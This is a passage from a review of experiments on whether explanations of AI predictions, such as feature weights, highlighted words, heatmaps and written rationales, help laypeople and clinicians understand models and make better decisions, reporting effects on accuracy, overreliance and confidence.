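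In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions best. Those who saw all eight coefficients guessed worst, behind people who saw no coefficients. Seeing the model therefore helped people predict it only when the model was simple.

Being better able to predict the model did not lead people to follow it more closely when doing so would have helped them. On the ten ordinary apartments, the model's errors were smaller on average than people's, so most people would have done better by copying it. But people who saw the two-feature formula departed from their model's predictions about as much as people who saw only the eight-feature model's output. They did report slightly more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

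Seeing the coefficients also made people worse at correcting the model's mistakes. On the three-bathroom apartment, they stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who saw no coefficients. The other apartment that the model overpriced was a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1,190,000. People who had any version of the model made larger errors on this apartment than people who worked without one.

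A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth to resemble the rest of the United States, gave nearly the same results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they met the model. This allowed the researchers to calculate the weight of advice, which is how far people move towards a recommendation:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

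Someone who starts at $600,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $800,000 has a weight of 0.5. The weight did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. This time, people who saw coefficients were no worse than others at correcting the model's mistakes, perhaps because they had already looked at each apartment on its own.

A pilot for that experiment suggests that people can start using a model's formula themselves, as well as understand it. Participants gave a first estimate of an apartment's price, saw the model's prediction, and moved on to the next apartment. Those shown the two-feature formula began giving first estimates close to predictions they hadn't seen yet. People who adopt the model's way of pricing will predict its output well, but they can no longer check it independently.

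The fourth experiment tested whether showing people the coefficients distracted them from the apartment itself. Some of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who didn't get the warning, people who saw the coefficients again did worse on the unusual apartments. Participants who got the warning corrected the model more, and seeing the coefficients no longer made a significant difference. The researchers no longer asked participants to guess the model's prediction, so people can't have been anchoring on their own guesses. The warning depended only on the apartment, so it needed no user model.

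All four experiments used laypeople and one kind of linear model, so the harm might not appear with experts, who would probably notice that a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms is unusual. The finding about simulation is harder to dismiss, because the people who best predicted the model's output made no better decisions with it.

### Setting the accuracy of the explanation

Colin and colleagues could not isolate the effect of faithfulness, because the maps they compared also differed in appearance and complexity. Baer and colleagues removed this confound in 2026 by making artificial heatmaps with exactly known errors. They showed 200 people jagged lines, each containing a peak or a valley that determined its class. Other bumps of similar size hid this feature, and a heatmap marked where to look. Depending on the group, the marked area overlapped the true location by 100%, 85%, 70%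 or 55%. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted the class that a simulated AI would give to 20 more.

| Overlap | Average accuracy | Described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Large errors in the explanation clearly hurt performance. The groups with 70% and 55% overlap did little better than guessing, with no meaningful difference between them. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, so if real attribution methods differ by about that much, the experiment can't show whether the difference matters to users. It also had no group without a heatmap, so it can't show whether the poor maps misled people or were simply useless.

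Even in the 100% group, where the heatmaps were perfect, many people stayed near chance, while 23 of 51 got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right. The heatmap marked the right place, but people had to work out for themselves that a peak meant one class and a valley the other. Colin and colleagues proposed the same gap between "where" and "what" for the foxes. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 people across the four groups described only the coloured area and not the line underneath.

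Participants who predicted accurately did not always describe the rule correctly. Of the 23 high scorers in the 100% group, 12 described the rule correctly, nine described a wrong one and two gave none. Some of them may have learned a pattern they could not put into words, which is plausible with jagged lines.

### Felt and tested understanding

How well people think they understand a model is a poor guide to how well they can predict it. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, 59% of people shown perfect heatmaps (100% overlap) agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% and 55% overlap, 40% and 37% still agreed, although these groups did barely better than chance. People's ratings of the explanations correlated weakly to moderately with their accuracy in the 100% group (0.28 to 0.43). In the other groups, where developers most need a warning that the explanations are bad, there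 was mostly almost no correlation.

In earlier studies, too, people's ratings were often a poor guide to how well they did. Hase and Bansal asked people to rate from 1 to 7 whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". On film reviews, a rise from 4 to 5 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, so the ratings had no clear relation to success. Participants also gave high ratings to a display that combined several methods, though it did not clearly improve their predictions. In the studies by Kim and colleagues, people rated their own understanding at an average of 3.8 out of 5 after the task, and 3.5 once they saw their scores. Several said they had expected to do better, and nobody reported doing better than expected.

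### Why predicting a model is not enough

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three things a person might understand: what determines the right answer, what determines the model's answer, and where the two differ. Forward simulation measures only knowledge of the model's answer. But someone who receives advice can already see the model's answer and has to decide whether it is right. A person who correctly computes the model's answer of $1,516,000 for the three-bathroom apartment still needs to know that extra bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment aren't worth $700,000.

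Knowing how a model works can help people who also know the subject. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the coefficient for bathrooms to design test cases that the model would get wrong. Unlike most of their participants, they had time to study the formula and a reason to look for its weaknesses.

Simulation tests also make people attend to explanations that they might otherwise skip. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a simulation task with a real decision, using photographs of 24 plates of food and a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. In the simulation task, people were told the fat content and guessed whether the AI would judge the plate to be above a given percentage of fat. In the decision task, other people judged this themselves, with the AI's recommendation available.

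Each participant who received explanations saw two kinds. One showed four plates that the AI classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised. In the simulation task, people trusted and preferred the similar plates. In the decision task, they trusted and preferred the ingredient lists, but were better at recognising the AI's errors when they saw the similar plates.

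A developer who asked people in the decision task which explanation they preferred would therefore have chosen the one that made errors harder to catch. People in the simulation task preferred the explanation that was better for catching errors, so their preferences did not predict those of people making decisions. This reversal is stronger evidence against relying on preference ratings than against relying on simulation scores. Wording may partly explain it, since the explanations in the decision task mentioned the AI's recommendation and those in the simulation task did not.

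An explanation can also improve decisions without improving people's understanding of the AI. In two experiments in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, 149 German estate agents predicted apartment prices and 200 finance and insurance professionals predicted whether borrowers would repay loans. They could delegate each prediction to an AI, but without seeing its answer first. Some participants first saw SHAP plots of how each feature affected the AI's predictions overall. They judged their own ability more accurately and delegated more often and more effectively, although they understood the AI no better than the others. Everyone in an experiment's explanation group saw the same plots, but the plots helped mainly when they showed participants that the AI's reasoning differed from their own, which reduced their overconfidence.

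## Decision accuracy in experiments with highlighted words and feature weights

When people make decisions rather than predict a model's output, an answer is correct only if it matches the truth. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) compared the accuracy of people shown highlighted words with that of people shown predictions alone. At first, the results seem to favor explanations.

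### Gains from following a better model

Lai and Tan asked crowdworkers to tell genuine TripAdvisor hotel reviews from fakes written by other crowdworkers. The model, a linear classifier that gives each word a fixed weight, was right on 87% of the 320 test reviews. Each condition had 80 participants, who each judged 20 reviews and earned a bonus for every right answer.

| What participants saw with the review | Accuracy |
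|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The prediction | 61.9% |
| The prediction and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| The prediction and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| The prediction and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| *AI alone* | 87.0% |

The highlights marked the ten words with the largest weights, with darker blue for larger weights. They raised accuracy by 10.6 percentage points over AI-only advice. But people working alone did no better than chance, so following the model more often would also have raised their accuracy.

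Participants who saw the highlights followed 78.7% of the model's predictions. Someone who followed 78.7% of the right predictions and 78.7% of the wrong ones would score about 71.2%, so greater acceptance can account for nearly all of the group's 72.5% accuracy. Participants followed right predictions somewhat more often than wrong ones, but the difference was not statistically significant in the group with highlights.

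Another group saw the prediction with the same number of words highlighted at random. They followed 73.4% of the predictions, significantly more than people who saw no highlights, so part of the effect did not depend on which words the model used. The real highlights added another 5.3 percentage points, which Lai and Tan take as a sign that people got useful information from the weights. The increase could also mean that sensible highlights are more persuasive than random ones.

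Statements about the model's accuracy had a similar effect even when they understated it. People told that the model was 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss, did significantly better than people told nothing. The advantage disappeared when the researchers added that this meant "correct 5 out of 10 times".

In some conditions, participants saw highlighted words but no prediction, and the colour did not show whether a word suggested a genuine review or a fake. Accuracy still rose slightly. One participant commented that a practice review full of highlighted "My's" and "I's" had been fake, so they looked for the same pattern in other reviews. The highlights may have helped only because the practice reviews had shown participants what some of the highlighted words indicated.

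Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) pointed out in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* that every aid in the hotel-review experiment tended to make participants accept the model's predictions more often, whether the predictions were right or wrong.

Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that the hotel-review result was typical. They tabulated eight comparisons from earlier studies of AI advice with explanations, and people with AI did not outperform the AI alone in any of them. The table below gives five of them besides Lai and Tan's. Where a paper had several experiments, Bansal and colleagues used the one in which people and the AI were most evenly matched.

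| Task | Measure | Person alone | Person with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews (a later study) | Accuracy | 54.6% | 74.0% | 86.3% |
| Income above $50,000 | Accuracy | 65% | 73% | 75% |
| Fat content of food | Accuracy | 46% | 74% | 75% |
| Risk of low blood oxygen | Ranking score (1 is perfect) | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Apartment prices | Average error | $331,000 | $232,000 | $200,000 |

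For Lai and Tan's experiment, Bansal and colleagues used the 74.6% decision accuracy of participants who saw the model's stated accuracy but no explanation. They mention one possible exception to the pattern, a 2005 study of book recommendations, but that study did not compare the explanations with something simpler, such as the book's title.

### Matching the model's accuracy to people's

If a model is much more accurate than people, they are usually wrong when they disagree with it, and it makes few errors for them to correct. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 crowdworkers, with about 100 in each condition. Besides the beer reviews, they used 50 book reviews and 20 multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of both the beer reviews and the book reviews,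 and on 65% of the law questions. People in the pilots scored 87% on beer, 85% on books and 67% on law.

The payment scheme discouraged participants from copying the AI's answers. In the review tasks, they earned five cents for each right answer, plus a bonus of 50 cents if they exceeded 90% accuracy or a dollar if they exceeded 95%. Someone who always followed the AI would be right 84% of the time and earn no bonus. Participants also learned the correct answer after each case, so they could find out where the AI tended to go wrong.

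For the reviews, LIME selected the words to highlight. One version highlighted only the evidence for the AI's answer, and another also highlighted the evidence against it in a second colour. The researchers worried that poor explanations might hide the benefit of good ones, so they added highlights by a human expert, one of the authors, who picked a short, convincing phrase for each side. No automatic method produced reasonable explanations for the law questions, so the researchers gave participants arguments of one or two sentences. They condensed the arguments for right answers from a test-preparation book and wrote the arguments for wrong answers in the same style.

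On beer reviews, people alone reached an accuracy of 0.82 and the AI alone reached 0.84. People who saw the AI's prediction and confidence reached 0.89. Accuracy was slightly lower with highlights, at 0.88, but the difference was not significant. The 95% interval, calculated from the reported spread of scores, runs roughly from a loss of two and a half percentage points to a gain of half a point, so a large benefit from highlights on this task is unlikely.

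The other two tasks gave the same result. People with the AI's advice did better than people alone or the AI alone, but adding explanations to the AI's confidence score did not significantly improve their accuracy. The expert's highlights were not significantly better than LIME's, although participants preferred them. Among participants judging beer reviews, 70% of those shown the expert's highlights called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those shown only its confidence score.

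Bansal and colleagues then separated the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong. On beer reviews and law questions, explaining the predicted answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so average accuracy did not show the increase in overreliance.

For book reviews, by contrast, explaining the predicted answer raised accuracy by 5% on the cases the AI got wrong. Most of those errors were easy for people to spot, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants who saw the AI make obvious mistakes learned to rely on it less. One participant reported giving up on its advice after two wrong answers. In a sample of written comments, 30% of participants in the book task said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer and 11% for law. The harm from explanations therefore depended partly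 on whether people could already spot the AI's mistakes on their own.

The researchers coded comments from participants who had seen explanations. Of these participants, 42% said they used the explanations, but only 5% said they used them to test the AI's reasoning. Another 9% said they used them to read faster. Participants also saw the AI's answer and the highlights before they had formed a judgement, which made it hard to consider a review independently.

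### Doubt without a better answer

In a pilot, highlighting the evidence for both answers had helped people when the AI was wrong but not when it was right. The best explanation therefore depended on whether the AI had made a mistake, which a program can't detect in advance. Bansal and colleagues used the AI's confidence as a substitute, because models make more of their mistakes when their confidence is low. Their adaptive explanations highlighted the evidence for both answers only when confidence fell below its median, which was 89.2% for beer reviews.

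The confidence score was a good guide to the AI's errors. Seven of the eight beer reviews that the AI got wrong were among the 25 below the threshold. But the score did not indicate which errors a particular person would miss. Bansal and colleagues noted that such a system could also take account of the user, but theirs used only the AI's confidence.

The adaptive explanations made people agree with the AI less often when its confidence was low, but did not significantly improve accuracy over confidence scores alone. This may be because the AI was right on 18 of the 25 low-confidence beer reviews, so disagreeing with it more often would usually have been a mistake. People needed to identify the seven reviews it got wrong, and a general reason for doubt could not help them do that.

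Zhang and colleagues had already encountered this limit in an experiment with confidence scores. Their 72 crowdworkers predicted whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000. For each person, participants saw eight facts, such as age and occupation, and for each fact, how many in ten people with the same value earned that much. They answered, saw information from the AI, and chose between their own answer and the AI's. In half of the conditions, they made this choice without seeing the AI's prediction.

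Showing people the AI's confidence changed how they relied on the AI in the intended way. They switched to its answer considerably more often when its confidence was above 80%, whereas without the display they switched about equally often at every confidence level. However, the accuracy of their final answers did not improve. People mostly agreed with the AI already when it was confident, so they had few answers to change. The cases where it was unsure were also hard for people, and their own answers were no better than the AI's.

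Zhang and colleagues also tried giving people information that the AI lacked. They trained a second model without marital status, the most important of the eight facts, and told participants it was missing. This made no significant difference to decision accuracy either, perhaps because the second model was almost as accurate as the first (83% against 84%).

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the confidence score with a bar chart of each fact's Shapley value. People's willingness to switch did not vary with the AI's confidence, just as when they saw only the prediction. Accuracy did not change significantly, and if anything it fell.

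Only nine people saw the charts, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on accuracy. But the comparison groups also had nine people each, and the effect of displayed confidence on switching was still large enough to be significant. If the charts had conveyed the AI's uncertainty as well as a number did, the experiment would probably have shown a similar effect.

In principle, the charts did show the AI's uncertainty, because the model is unsure when the bars for and against a high income nearly cancel. Zhang and colleagues suspect that participants without training in machine learning checked whether the longest bars made sense instead of adding them all up. For example, marital status was often the main reason for predicting a high income, whether or not the model was sure, so a reader who found that reason sensible would have been reassured even in uncertain cases.

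### Errors that shift from one kind to another

In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) showed participants comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and asked what share of readers would call each one toxic: under a quarter, a quarter to a half, a half to three quarters, or more. The correct answers came from 54 other people who had rated each comment. The researchers oversampled the model's errors so that participants could not improve by copying it. The model was right on only 37.5% of the comments, while people without help were right on 54.4%.

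The model consisted of two neural networks. The first selected words from the comment, and the second made the prediction from those words alone. The highlights therefore showed exactly which words the prediction depended on, whereas post-hoc explanations only estimate this. Two other versions highlighted less. One showed only the most telling passage, and the other marked words that a much simpler model associated with toxicity, regardless of context.

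The experiment had 480 participants, 80 in each of six conditions, and each participant judged 48 comments. The researchers planned for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in accuracy.

| What participants saw with the comment | Accuracy | Agreement with the model | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.4% | 43.2% | 10.2 |
| Highlights only | 51.4% | 43.6% | 9.8 |
| Prediction only | 52.5% | 53.5% | 11.9 |
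| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 53.3% | 10.0 |
| Prediction and single passage | 52.6% | 51.9% | 10.7 |
| Prediction and keywords | 51.8% | 53.1% | 9.9 |

Seeing the model's prediction made people more likely to agree with it, although the instructions warned that it was "not entirely reliable". Highlights did not significantly change people's agreement with the model or their accuracy. None of the three kinds of highlight did better than the others, so selecting words in a more elaborate way had no measurable benefit over using a list of keywords.

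Highlights changed which errors people made. When people saw no prediction, highlights raised the share of answers that underestimated a comment's toxicity from 27.6% to 35.3% and lowered the share that overestimated it from 17.9% to 13.3%. When people also saw the prediction, the changes were in the same direction but smaller and not significant.

Carton and colleagues think people concentrated on the highlighted words and overlooked toxic content elsewhere. A comment that the model classified as harmless usually had no highlights, so people had nothing to question. Highlighting could therefore hurt a website where missed abuse matters more than false alarms, even with overall accuracy unchanged.

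The clearest benefit of highlights was speed. People took longer when they saw a prediction, presumably because they had to reconcile it with their own opinion, and highlights removed that delay. This could help a moderation team with thousands of comments to read. But people might otherwise have spent that time examining their disagreements with the model, and Carton and colleagues suggest leaving highlights out in some cases where speed is unimportant.

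### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Highlighted words and bar charts leave readers to work out how the features combine. Rules are more explicit. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021) tested rules from anchor LIME, a successor to LIME. An anchor is a condition that settles the prediction regardless of the case's other features. For example, if the model predicts a high income for any married person with a degree, whatever their age or working hours, then being married and having a degree is an anchor.

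The 300 crowdworkers each judged 50 cases and received feedback on the outcomes. Half predicted incomes from census records, a task on which the AI was right in about 84% of cases. The other half predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, where the AI was right in about 69%. Within each half, the researchers randomly assigned people to work alone, with the AI's prediction, or with the prediction and a rule.

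On the census records, people given a prediction, with or without a rule, did better than people alone. The two groups with predictions did not differ significantly. Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without the AI-only condition they could easily have concluded that explanations improve decisions. On the criminal records, neither kind of advice made a significant difference. People alone scored 63.7%, fairly close to the AI's score.

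People followed correct advice more often than wrong advice, so they had some ability to recognise errors, but the rules did not significantly improve it. Of the 200 people who received advice, 14 were more accurate than the AI on their own set of cases. Ten of them had seen only the prediction, and four had also seen the rule. The study had enough participants to detect a medium-sized effect but might have missed a small benefit from the rules.

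Alufaisan and colleagues noted that the two earlier experiments they knew of in which explanations seemed to help used hotel reviews and photographs of food, while those in which explanations did not help used tables of facts. They suggested that explanations may help only when the material is highly intuitive. Hotel reviews fit this idea poorly, since people judging them without the model's help did no better than guessing. A simpler reason for the improvement with hotel reviews is that the model was much more accurate than the participants.

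Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, tested the effect of task knowledge more directly. They used one task that laypeople know something about, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, and one they know little about, predicting the main kind of tree covering a piece of land. In randomised experiments, they showed participants one of four common types of explanation. They assessed whether each type helped people understand the model better, recognise its uncertainty and trust it when they should.

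The effects differed considerably between the tasks. Many of the explanations met none of the three criteria on the forest task, while feature attributions met more of them on the reoffending task. Readers who have expectations about crime can notice when a model gives a strange weight to a defendant's age, but those who have never thought about how elevation affects tree cover have no basis for judging the weight it gets.

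The two tasks also differ in other ways, such as their data and difficulty, so familiarity may not explain the whole difference. Meeting the three criteria doesn't guarantee better decisions. Alufaisan and colleagues also used a reoffending task, and their rules did not significantly improve accuracy on it.

### Showing the prediction before the explanation

Most of these experiments compared different groups of people, with and without explanations. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, instead gave the same people first a prediction and then an explanation. In each visual puzzle, the participants, 27 master's students, had to work out the rules behind a grid of shapes and choose the missing panel from eight options. They answered alone, saw the AI's answer and could revise theirs, then saw an explanation and could revise again.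 They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 each time.

| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the AI's answer | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The prediction improved people's accuracy but did not make them more confident. The explanation raised only their confidence, and there was no sign that it helped them catch the AI's mistakes. In the trials that Cohen and colleagues analysed by whether the AI was right, accuracy on puzzles the AI got wrong was 33.7% both before and after the explanation. On puzzles it got right, accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%.

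The students saw two types of explanation in separate blocks. One was an occlusion heatmap, a feature attribution made by covering small squares of the image in turn and recording how much the model's score for its answer changed. The other was a written rationale from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Anthropic language model that also supplied the answers in that block. Neither type was tailored to the reader. The figures in the table combine both types, so they don't isolate the effect of heatmaps.

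The study was small. It also had no group that got a third look at the puzzle without an explanation, so some of the extra confidence may have come from having more time to think. Each block ended once a student had disagreed with the AI four times, so students who often disagreed with it completed fewer puzzles.

A second experiment largely confirmed the finding about accuracy. Cohen and colleagues randomly assigned 100 students to solve ten puzzles alone or with one of four kinds of AI support. The AI was right on six of the ten. Students working alone scored 24.6%, and those with support scored between 53.5% and 60.5%. Students shown heatmaps, written rationales or the model's probabilities for each option were not significantly more accurate than those shown only the prediction.

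Written explanations helped much more in a third experiment, with 80 students and ten LSAT questions. ChatGPT-5 again answered six of the ten correctly. The students' accuracy was 48.5% when they saw only its answer, 47.0% when they also saw its probabilities, and 55.5% with the expert explanations that Bansal and colleagues had used. It was 72.5% with explanations written by ChatGPT-5, significantly higher than in every other condition and above ChatGPT-5's own 60%.

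Students who read ChatGPT-5's explanations accepted more of its right answers than students who saw only the answer (89.2% against 62.5%) and corrected more of its wrong ones (47.5% against 27.5%). They were better at telling good advice from bad, so greater acceptance cannot explain their gain in accuracy. The result is an important exception to the pattern in the earlier experiments, although it comes from 20 students per condition and one set of questions.

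The explanations may have worked because they were about the problem as well as the model. The researchers asked ChatGPT-5 to describe what each of the four answers said and how it related to the argument in the question. Students could check these descriptions against the text, which is much harder to do with a word's weight or a patch of colour. Cohen and colleagues also suggest that written reasoning suits verbal questions better than visual puzzles, where students must translate the words back into shapes. Even with these explanations, the students failed to correct more than half of the AI's wrong answers.

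## Experiments with clinicians and medical images

Most participants in the experiments described so far were crowdworkers or students. Professionals such as clinicians might notice more easily when an explanation makes no sense, because they know the subject. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two.

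A count like this can't show why the results differ. The experiments used different baselines, and clinicians could check some explanations much more easily than others.

### Circuit boards and lung lesions

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, tested heat maps on professionals doing realistic versions of their jobs. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers inspected 200 photographs of circuit boards, 28 of which had a defect such as a missing component. Online, 113 American radiologists inspected 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed a lung lesion. Each group averaged more than 13 years of experience.

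For each image, the AI gave a score from 0 to 100, and participants knew that a score below 90 indicated a possible problem. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see either the score alone, which is AI-only advice, or the score with a heat map of the suspicious area. No participants worked without AI.

Since most images were normal, someone who cleared every image would usually be right. The researchers therefore measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of problems people caught and the share of normal images they cleared. Clearing every image would give a score of 50%.

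| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heat map | Radiology, score only | Radiology, with heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions caught | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Heat maps raised the factory workers' balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95% interval 3.3 to 12.0). Workers who saw them followed more of the AI's correct predictions and overruled more of its wrong ones, and they took no longer. Nearly three quarters of these workers did better than the AI alone, which scored 95.6%.

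Workers could easily check these heat maps by eye. The maps marked places where a board differed from a faultless one, so a worker could look there and see that a component was missing. Workers also had only about ten seconds per board, which left little time to search for a defect without help.

The benefit did not depend on professional experience. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with crowdworkers, heat maps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points and the share of defects caught by 11.3 points, compared with 7.7 and 11.0 points among factory workers. Laypeople can evidently spot many of these defects once they know where to look.

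Heat maps helped radiologists less than they helped people inspecting circuit boards. The radiologists' balanced accuracy rose by 4.7 percentage points (95% interval 1.1 to 8.3), but they caught no more lesions and improved only by raising fewer false alarms. The reported averages imply that the share of normal X-rays they cleared rose from about 68% to 77%. With heat maps, they overruled slightly fewer of the AI's wrong predictions. The lung maps were probably harder to check than the circuit board maps, because a radiologist can look at the marked area and still be unsure whether it shows a lesion.

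The figures for wrong predictions come from very few images. The AI's reported accuracy implies that it misjudged only five of the 200 boards and five of the 50 X-rays, so heat maps could have a quite different effect on other errors.

### Biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a model that is systematically wrong. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause in each case was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to the magazine The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. Each clinician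 saw six predictions, some from models that the researchers had deliberately biased.

The standard model's predictions and image-based explanations together raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 points compared with no AI. Most of that gain came from the predictions. Accuracy was 1.5 points higher with explanations than with predictions alone, and Senoner and colleagues compare this figure with their own results.

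In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, much more than standard predictions raised it. Jabbour and colleagues estimated that explanations recovered 2.3 of those points, but this improvement was not statistically significant.

Explanations should be especially useful against a biased model because they could reveal that it keeps using the wrong evidence, but clinicians would have had to notice this within a few cases and know which parts of an X-ray the model should have used. The explanations also covered only the image, while the diagnosis depended on symptoms and other findings too, so clinicians could not settle the diagnosis by looking at a highlighted area. In Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour said that developers still have a lot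 to do before clinicians can understand from an explanation why a model made a decision.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment without deliberate bias in which saliency maps still added little. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with an AI's prediction, then with a saliency map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map, but the second increase was not significant.

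Explanations can also fail to improve decisions when the AI is much more accurate than the professionals. Gomez, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance in specialist AI*, asked 87 optometrists whether to refer patients for glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. The optometrists were right 51% of the time alone and 60% with AI, while the AI alone was right 80% of the time. Those who saw explanations followed the AI's referral advice more closely, but their accuracy did not improve, and post-hoc explanations increased overreliance.

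Following an 80%-accurate AI more closely would normally raise accuracy, so the optometrists probably did some of their extra agreeing when the AI was wrong. They worked in primary care and lacked some of the specialist knowledge needed to judge the AI's reasons. In that respect, they were more like laypeople than the factory inspectors were.

### Written explanations and saliency maps

Clinicians have to work out what matters in the area a saliency map highlights, whereas a written explanation can state it. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared the two types of explanation in a study of 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists.

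Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For each one, the AI suggested a finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant answered whether the finding was not present, maybe present or definitely present. Participants saw 20 suggestions with no explanation, 20 with a Grad-CAM saliency map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The written explanations came from a model trained on radiology reports and described details such as the location and size of a finding. Participants believed they were using four AI systems, but the same model made all the suggestions. The researchers chose cases so that 70% of the suggestions were right.

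Three radiologists rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained. This measure differs from faithfulness, and an explanation can contain mostly correct information even when the suggestion is wrong.

Averaged over all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with text than with saliency maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both together. Text was most misleading when the AI's suggestion was wrong but the explanation was relatively accurate. Participants were then 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation. In one such case, a highly rated explanation misled participants into agreeing with the AI's wrong suggestion of bleeding in the lungs.

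A saliency map can expose an error by highlighting an area that makes no sense. When participants correctly rejected the AI's advice, they rated the less accurate maps as more useful. They did not do this with text explanations, perhaps because errors are harder to notice in a fluent sentence than in a misplaced coloured patch.

Text and saliency maps together helped most when accurate explanations came with right suggestions and inaccurate explanations came with wrong ones. In those cases, people were 6.3 points more accurate with both than with no explanation. When explanations and suggestions did not match in this way, saliency maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. A developer can't pick out the helpful explanations in advance. Some effects were no longer significant after Kayser and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, but the benefit of combining text and maps remained.

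On average, participants ranked the system with written explanations first and the one with saliency maps last, behind the one with no explanation. They thought the system with maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate. As in the experiment with plates of food, people preferred explanations that made the AI's errors harder to catch.

Explanations also slowed people down. The average decision took 36.0 seconds without an explanation and 43.1 seconds with both text and a map. *Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows* (2026) raises the same concern about ophthalmologists' diagnoses and treatment decisions.

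### Boxes and typical examples

In 2022, researchers tested two other ways of explaining advice about chest X-rays. They recruited 220 American physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and 88 practiced internal or emergency medicine. Each physician judged eight cases, receiving correct advice on six and wrong advice on two. Some saw a local explanation, a box around the part of the X-ray that supported the AI's diagnosis. Others saw a global explanation, a typical X-ray of the disease the AI had named.

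When the advice was right, doctors who saw boxes reached the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those who saw typical examples. The doctors who saw boxes also spent about four seconds less on the advice. A box marks where to look, but a doctor who sees a typical example has to decide whether it resembles the patient's X-ray in the ways that matter.

When the advice was wrong, doctors reached the correct diagnosis in 23.6% of cases with boxes and 26.1% with typical examples, a difference that was not significant. The boxes led doctors to agree with the AI more quickly, whether it was right or wrong. Each doctor saw only two pieces of wrong advice, so the study could have missed a moderate difference in accuracy.

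This experiment had no AI-only condition, so the boxes may have worked better than the typical examples without being any better than the AI's prediction alone. Radiologists also simulated the explanations, drawing the boxes and choosing the examples to imitate an accurate AI. A saliency map computed from a real model might highlight a larger or less relevant area.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* calls for similar caution because it gave participants only correct advice, so accepting more of it could only help.

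### Explaining melanoma in dermatologists' terms

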